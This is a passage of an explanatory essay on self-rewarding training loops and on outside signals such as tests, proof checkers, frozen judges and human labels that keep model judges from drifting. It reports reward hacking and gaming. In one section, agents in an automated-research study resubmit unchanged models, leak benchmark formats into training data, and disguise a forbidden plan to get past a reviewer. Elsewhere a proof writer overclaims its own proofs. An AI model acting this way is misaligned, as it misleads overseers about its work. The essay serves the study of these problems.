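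To learn more, the agent needs an assumption about how much corruption there is, and usually better data. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes a state's reward only while in that state, so it has no other evidence against which to check a high reward from a corrupt state. With *decoupled feedback*, the agent can also learn about a state from other states, for instance by asking a person in the kitchen about the shower.

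Here is an example with three states, where only the kitchen is truly worth 1 and only the shower is corrupt:

| Robot's location | Report on kitchen | Report on hallway | Report on shower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kitchen | **1** | 0 | 0 |
| Hallway | 1 | **0** | 0 |
| Shower | 0 | 0 | **1** |

An ordinary agent sees only the bold entries. Assuming at most one state is corrupt, those entries fit four possible sets of true rewards for the kitchen, hallway and shower: (1, 0, 1), (0, 0, 1), (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0). With decoupled feedback, the agent sees the whole table, and a majority vote in each column gives the true rewards, (1, 0, 0).

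The general theorem assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other and that at most $q$ states are corrupt. The agent can then learn every true reward if, for each state, it gets a report from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ states. For $q=1$, the second condition requires at least three states. Two reports would be enough if they agreed, but if they disagreed there would be no majority.

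In a self-rewarding loop, each version of the judge corresponds to a state. A lenient judge scoring its own model's answers is like a corrupt state reporting its own reward. Having it score an answer eleven times reduces noise but doesn't add a second observer. Earlier checkpoints or other models could add observers, but the theorem requires that only a minority of judges be corrupt and that the rest be entirely correct, and judges often share errors. If all of them are wrong in the same consistent way, no agent can detect the error.

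Everitt and colleagues also found a partial remedy that needs no extra data. The agent picks at random among many states with high observed rewards instead of choosing the one with the highest. Its average regret is at most about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1 if good states are plentiful, the agent can stay in the state it chooses, and at most 0.1% of states are corrupt. The remedy works only while corrupt states are rare among those that score well, so training that makes a flawed style more common undermines it.

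### Standards the model already has

One reply to the argument is that the loop starts with a standard learned from people. A model's pretraining data includes an enormous number of reviews, corrections, arguments and marked examples in which people explain what makes work good or bad. Everitt and colleagues (2017) considered stories a promising source of decoupled feedback for much the same reason, since a story can be told almost anywhere and can describe the value of almost any situation. Yuan and colleagues called their seed judgments "not strictly necessary", because a model that follows instructions can already judge to some extent.

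This reply shows that the initial standard can contain real information about quality, as Llama-3.1-8B's good start suggests, but not that the information will survive training, which changes the weights that store it. Llama-3.2-3B had also been trained on a great deal of human writing, and its judgments still deteriorated. The reply is therefore a better argument for keeping a frozen copy of the judge than for updating it.

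### What consistency can show

A second reply is that a model can find some of its mistakes without an outside signal, by looking for contradictions. If a judge ranks A above B, B above C and C above A, at least one of those verdicts must be wrong.

Consistency among verdicts is some evidence that they are right. Suppose the true order is A, B, C and each of the three pairwise verdicts is independently right 80% of the time. All three are right 51% of the time. The verdicts form a contradictory cycle 16% of the time, and in the remaining cases all three are right 61% of the time.

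But checking for consistency works only if the judge is already right more often than wrong. A judge that is wrong 80% of the time also contradicts itself 16% of the time, and discarding those cases raises the share of completely reversed orders, again from 51% to 61%. Reversing every verdict leaves consistency unchanged, just as swapping a world for its mirror leaves the observed rewards unchanged. The theorem in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, the strongest formal version of this reply, has the same limit because it guarantees confidence, not accuracy.

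### People revise their standards too

The third reply is that people are in the same position, because nobody can check their own judgment without relying on it. People revise their moral, scientific and artistic standards using other beliefs they already hold, and philosophers call this mutual adjustment of principles and particular judgments *reflective equilibrium*. If the argument showed that a self-revised standard could never improve, it would also rule out much of human progress.

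That is a good reason to reject the general claim that a standard must be fixed to be worth anything, but it doesn't show that current training loops revise their standards well. Everitt and colleagues (2017) point out that people learn values from several sources, including pleasure and pain, watching others, stories, and their parents' judgments. These sources can contradict one another, as decoupled feedback requires. Physical results can also expose a bad engineering standard, since a bridge built to one may fall down whatever the engineer thinks of it.

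People can also examine a change before they accept it. A teacher who notices that marks have risen since September can reread the old essays, check what earned the higher marks, and decide whether the earlier standard was too harsh or the present one is too soft. The plain loop has no such step. Adding one would help, but the system could still miss its own mistakes, just as a teacher who rereads only their own marking could miss one that a colleague would see at once.

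## Outside signals that keep self-made criteria honest

The colleague can catch the teacher's mistake because the colleague knows something about good essays and has a standard that has not moved along with the teacher's. An anchor for a training loop needs the same two properties. Training must not change it, and it must carry information about true quality. A coin toss meets only the first condition. A judge that shares the policy's weights may meet the second when training starts, but it fails the first because training changes those weights.

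An outside signal is useful only for the information it adds to the training loop. If it matches the model's own judgment on every answer, including it won't change any updates, however accurate it is.

### Seven candidates

The table lists the signals roughly in order of how much information they add, from least to most. The order of the middle rows depends on the task.

| Signal | Does it stay fixed? | Information about quality | Helps against | Runs out when |
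| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen copy of the model | Yes | Only what the model knew at the start | Drift | The policy finds the copy's blind spots |
| Human labels from before training | The labels do, but a judge trained on them may not | Human opinion of older answers | Drift | New answers stop resembling the labelled ones |
| Judge from another model family | Yes, unless its provider updates it | A partly independent opinion | Drift, some gaming | Both models make the same mistake |
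| Fitness measure | Yes | Whether the task succeeded | Gaming of the reward | The measure omits part of the task |
| Program execution | Yes, if the policy can't edit the tests | Whether code passes its tests | Drift and gaming; reveals collapse | The tests miss a case |
| Fresh human labels | Yes, though persuasive answers can mislead people | Human opinion of current answers | Drift and gaming; reveals collapse | People can't judge the work reliably |
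| Proof checker | Yes | Whether a formal proof is valid | Drift and gaming; reveals collapse | Nobody can state the task formally |

These signals differ in cost as well as in the information they provide. A frozen copy requires only the computation to run it. Test suites and proof checkers cost very little per answer once someone has written the tests or put the theorem into a formal language. A strong judge from another company costs more, and human labels are the most expensive, especially if only a specialist can judge the answer. A fitness measure like Eureka's requires a full training run for each measurement.

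The frozen copy ranks low because, like EvoRubric's screen, it shares the starting model's mistakes. But developers can add information before they freeze a judge. *Reward Engine* (2026) tests a reward on counterexamples, accepts a repair only if the repaired reward still handles all the earlier cases, and then keeps the reward fixed during use.

An outside signal doesn't have to supply the whole reward. In RLCER, known answers only determined which of the policy's own criteria counted. Several weak signals can also reinforce each other, but the corrupted-reward theorem guarantees success only if sound reports outnumber corrupt ones.

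### Checkable structure against confidence

He et al., who found that training on votes and confidence eventually collapses, also tested a reward that uses the structure of the task. They chose Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Making 94 from 4, 6 and 25 takes some searching, but it is easy to check that 4 × 25 − 6 = 94.

In one experiment, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base were trained on 4,000 puzzles and tested on another 1,000. One version of each model marked its own solutions right or wrong and trained on those verdicts. Another trained on the average log-probability of its answers, and a third on the verdicts of a program that evaluated each expression.

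At both sizes, the models that marked their own work solved more test puzzles than those trained on confidence. The share of their verdicts that matched the program's fell until about step 200, then recovered and settled above 50%. He and colleagues attribute the dip to exploitation of the verifier. The true reward rose throughout, so the models were solving more puzzles even while their verdicts became less accurate.

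This self-marking fails the first condition for an anchor, though they classify it as an external reward, because the model applying the fixed rules of arithmetic kept changing. He and colleagues argue that a verifier that runs code or checks arithmetic stays equally reliable as the policy improves. That is true of a program, but a model in the same role gave many wrong verdicts, and its success depended on how well it followed instructions. The base 1.7B model learned with only one of two verification prompts. The instruction-tuned version learned with both, and rose from above 60% to above 80%.

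The experiment is therefore better evidence of a generation–verification gap on Countdown than of an outside signal. In practice, the program would be the obvious choice for this task, since it takes almost no compute and makes no mistakes.

### Experts behind a grader of graders

No program can check a proof written in ordinary language. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to grade such proofs and relied on mathematicians to make its grades accurate.

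They collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Experts scored a sample of the proofs 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors, and 0 for fatally flawed. The grader, which the paper calls a verifier, lists the errors it finds and gives a score $s'$. If the expert's score is $s$, the verifier earns

$$1-|s'-s|$$

This reward let the verifier give a bad proof the right score while listing errors that weren't there. So experts also scored the verifier's written analyses, and the team used these scores to train a *meta-verifier*, which checks whether the reported errors exist and justify the score. The team multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score with invented errors earned little. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its proof scores stayed as accurate as before. These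 ratings came from the meta-verifier, so they are weaker evidence than expert ratings would be.

Unlike the judge in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, the verifier gains nothing from generosity, because it earns most when it matches an expert.

The team then trained a proof writer against the verifier. At first, the writer tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The researchers made it assess each proof after writing it, and rewarded well-formatted answers with

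$$0.76\,s+0.24\,\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\,m$$

where $s$ is now the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the writer's own score and $m$ is the rating of its self-assessment. If the verifier gives a proof 0, calling it perfect earns nothing, while admitting that it fails earns up to 0.24. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1.

As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to find, and the team began to automate the labelling. The verifier analysed each new proof many times, and every analysis that reported an error went through repeated meta-verification. If enough confirmed analyses gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If no reported error was confirmed, it received 1. The system discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts.

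This process replaced human labels completely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment. Experts also graded the finished system's best proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the top human score was 90. That outside check makes serious drift over those two rounds unlikely, but it doesn't show how many more rounds the automatic labels could have supported.

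### Borrowing accuracy from checkable tasks

A request for a short story leaves even less to verify. In 2025, Moonshot AI handled such requests by having its model Kimi K2 rank its own answers. K2 first learned to judge from preference data. Acting as the critic, it then compared answers in pairs, using general rubrics for a good assistant, rules meant to prevent reward hacking, and criteria that people wrote for particular kinds of request.

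K2 also trains on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, and its developers use its latest attempts at those tasks to keep updating the critic. For example, if tests show that one of two programs works, the critic can learn to prefer it. The critic changes along with the policy, but the checks used to correct it stay fixed.

Moonshot hopes that a critic that judges mathematics and code well will also judge stories and advice well. It has published its reasons for expecting this transfer, but no comparison with a critic that didn't receive the updates. Other evidence is mixed. Yu and colleagues improved a judge's general accuracy by training it on verdicts they had checked, but some of those checks used human preferences. Frontier models, which are very good at mathematics and code, still scored near chance on the research proposals in *TASTE*.

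This method also can't correct a bias that no checkable task penalises. For example, the critic could judge every mathematics problem correctly and still favour flowery prose in stories.

### Agents working to a measure they did not write

An outside measure can guide a whole research project as well as a single training run. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked teams of Claude Opus 4.8 agents to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. An agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, read the score and tried again.

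The score for each kind of misbehaviour combined three to five benchmarks that the agents had not written. Let $c_b$ be the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score that a method closes on benchmark $b$. With $n$ benchmarks, the agents tried to raise the geometric mean

$$\Big(\prod_{b} c_b\Big)^{1/n}$$

A method that closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scores 0, although its ordinary average would be 40%. The agents never saw the test questions or knew about a further benchmark that the researchers held back. The researchers also used separate tests to disqualify methods that damaged the model's general abilities.

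For all ten problems, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in nearly every case they reduced misbehaviour in audits where another model held multi-turn conversations with the trained one. About three-quarters of the methods used the trained model's own outputs as data. A model can therefore supply much of its own training material as long as the measure of success comes from outside it.

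The measure had to be broad. One team worked on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in a document. Its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third. In a similar test on jailbreaks, a model could easily score well by refusing everything. On one benchmark, the methods that the researchers rejected for refusing too many harmless requests closed 80% of the gap, while the methods they accepted closed 29%.

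Even the combined score became less informative near the top. The untrained model scored 7.5 for deception in the audits, where lower is better. A method near the bottom of the agents' ranking scored 8.1, one in the middle scored 5.4, and the top-ranked method scored 5.7. Above about the middle of the ranking, better benchmark scores no longer came with better audit results, although the researchers audited only four methods for this problem.

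A monitor also flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. Other agents copied a benchmark's format into the training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of these cases became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues warn that an agent that optimized harder for its score could tamper with the evaluation.

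All ten problems already had benchmarks, but an outside measure can't help with failures that nobody knows how to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that important parts of alignment research have no benchmarks, and that work on them could look convincing while containing errors that neither people nor agents notice.

### Collapse under a correct reward

A reward can meet both conditions for an anchor and still not keep training stable. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on programming problems with a reward of 1 if the model's code passed the tests and 0 otherwise. In one long run, the pass rate climbed from 25% to 81% within 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200.

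The reward fell along with the quality of the code, whereas gaming would have kept the reward high. The tests still graded each program correctly, so they revealed the collapse but did not prevent it. Lin suggests that training first strengthened useful habits and then narrowed the model to a few brittle ones, overwriting its broader ability to write code.

In the main experiments, the model trained for ten stages of 20 steps each. Lin used REINFORCE, the basic method, which makes answers more likely in proportion to their reward. Lin did not subtract the group average from the rewards, so training reinforced working programs but never directly discouraged broken ones.

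| Training method (7B model) | Average final pass rate | Number of runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| REINFORCE | 11.8% | 5 |
| REINFORCE with early stopping | 22.2% | 3 |
| GRPO | 20.7% | 5 |
| GRPO with early stopping | 17.0% | 3 |

With early stopping, each stage starts from the previous stage's best checkpoint and ends about three steps after the step at which the previous stage peaked. This helped REINFORCE, but one of the three runs that combined it with GRPO fell to zero in the final stage. GRPO alone kept more of its gains from one stage to the next, but its pass rate still dropped about 17 points from its peak within an average stage, as it did under REINFORCE. A KL penalty, which penalizes moving away from a reference model, lowered the pass rate. After three stages of 50 steps, models with the penalty passed 8% and 0% of problems, compared with 22% without it.

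The untrained model passed about 25%, so the remedy limited the damage without producing a lasting gain. The study is narrow, covering two sizes of one older model family with 50 training problems per stage, and the 200-step collapse comes from a single run. A pilot run on Gemma-3-4B also peaked and fell to zero. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 have improved over much longer training with checkable rewards, so this kind of collapse is avoidable.

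Early stopping works here because the pass rate, unlike the score from an exploited rubric judge, shows a developer where the peak was.

### How many labels, and for which questions

True answers to a small share of the questions can help a great deal. In *TraPO*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 1,000 questions with answers and 3,000 without. The model averaged 42.6% on six mathematics benchmarks, while the best method without labels reached 38.3% after training on 45,000 questions. Training on the 1,000 labelled questions alone gave about 39.4%, and adding the other 3,000 with a confidence reward raised that by only 0.6 points.

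*TraPO* gained 3.2 points from the same questions by training on only some of them. It tracks how often the model answers each labelled question correctly over the course of training. For each unlabelled question, it tracks how often the model's answers agree with the majority vote, and it trains on the question only if this curve resembles those of the labelled questions. *GeoMin* (2026) argues that this filter discards useful questions, because not every question follows the average curve.

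In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked which questions most need labels giving the correct answer. They trained Qwen3 base models with labels for 20% of the questions and averaged their results over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Source of the reward | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| True labels for a random 20%, votes for the rest | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
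| True labels for a chosen 20%, votes for some of the rest | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| True labels for every question | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Labels for a random fifth of the questions made almost no difference, and training still collapsed. The successful method, called CARE, looks for questions where the true answer would change the update most. If $A$ is the list of normalised GRPO scores under the true answer and $\tilde A$ is the list under the majority vote, it measures the distance

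$$\lVert A-\tilde A\rVert_2$$

A label helps more when the model already finds the right answer some of the time. Suppose the model writes eight solutions and four share the same wrong answer, which wins the vote. The distance is 5.0 if two of the other four are right, but only 2.8 if none is, because every solution then scores zero under the true answer and the label only cancels a bad update.

Calculating the distance requires the true answer, so CARE uses two small classifiers trained on the labels bought so far. The first estimates whether the majority answer is right, and CARE trains on the votes this classifier rates most likely to be right. The second estimates the distance for the remaining questions. CARE buys labels for those with the highest estimates and drops the rest. Dropping them helps a lot, as the 8B model reached only 39.5% when the researchers chose labels by the true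 distance but kept all the other votes.

On the 1.7B model, CARE matched full labelling with labels for 40% of the questions. Wang and colleagues also found that removing only the wrong votes kept training stable. Wrong votes evidently do harm later in training, though they may largely cancel out over the first 20 steps, as Wilson and colleagues found.

Checkable answers can also stabilise training that uses a language model as the judge. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), two very small models collapsed when they trained without such answers, and adding a reward for correct answers prevented the collapse.

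### How often to check, and on what sample

Checks have to be frequent enough to catch a failure while it is happening. In Lin's long run, a check every 100 steps would have missed the peak.

*RecurSE* (2026) uses a small set of human-verified cases to monitor a judge that trains on its own evaluations. The system regularly tests the judge on these cases and stops training when the results show that the judge is about to get worse. A set of 100 cases can catch a sudden failure but not slow drift. Suppose a judge's accuracy falls from 80% to 75%, and each check uses a new random sample. With 100 cases per check, the standard error of the difference is about 6 points, so the fall can't be distinguished from sampling noise. With 1,000 cases, the standard error is under 2 points.

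A fixed test set also wears out as the model improves. *The Verification Tax* (2026) works this out for calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If the error starts at $E_0$ and each round multiplies it by $\gamma$, confirming the improvement after round $K$ takes about

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{2K}E_0^2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

labelled items, where $\varepsilon$ is the model's error rate. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, $E_0=0.10$ and an error that halves every round, the first halving takes 20 items and each later one takes four times as many as the one before. The sixth would take about 20,000, which is more than the 14,000 questions in MMLU. The paper puts the practical limit for MMLU at four rounds.

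Old labels also go out of date when the error can drift. The paper estimates that a medical system whose calibration error may move by one percentage point a month would need about 3,100 new labels a month to know the error to within two points. Halving that tolerance would take 16 times as many. The drift rates are assumptions, so the steep increase in labels needed is more informative than the exact numbers.

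*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes how a deployed system collects new human labels. At least three people rate each sampled explanation, and the majority decides. If the judge scores more than two standard deviations below the average rater, the team retunes the judge's rubric on the enlarged sample. A person reviews the new rubric before release, and the old one stays available in case the change goes wrong. The raters also found explanations that met every required criterion but were confusing to read. Comparing the judge with its rubric would not have revealed this problem, because the rubric didn't cover it.

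The choice of sample matters most when mistakes are rare, because a judge that never reports one will still agree with people almost all the time. *What to Edit Next* (2026) addressed this in an audit of a system that suggests image edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was from a different model family than the training judge and played no part in training, checked for suggestions that didn't fit the image. Experts then reviewed all 435 suggestions it flagged and a random sample of 841 it cleared, without knowing which were which.

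Each cleared suggestion in the sample represented about 20 cleared suggestions. Suppose the experts had confirmed 400 of the flags and found 10 mistakes among the cleared suggestions. Those 10 would represent about 200 missed mistakes, so Gemini would have caught 400 of about 600 mistakes, or about two-thirds. A simple random sample of the same size would have included only about 30 flagged suggestions, too few to measure precisely how often the flags were right.
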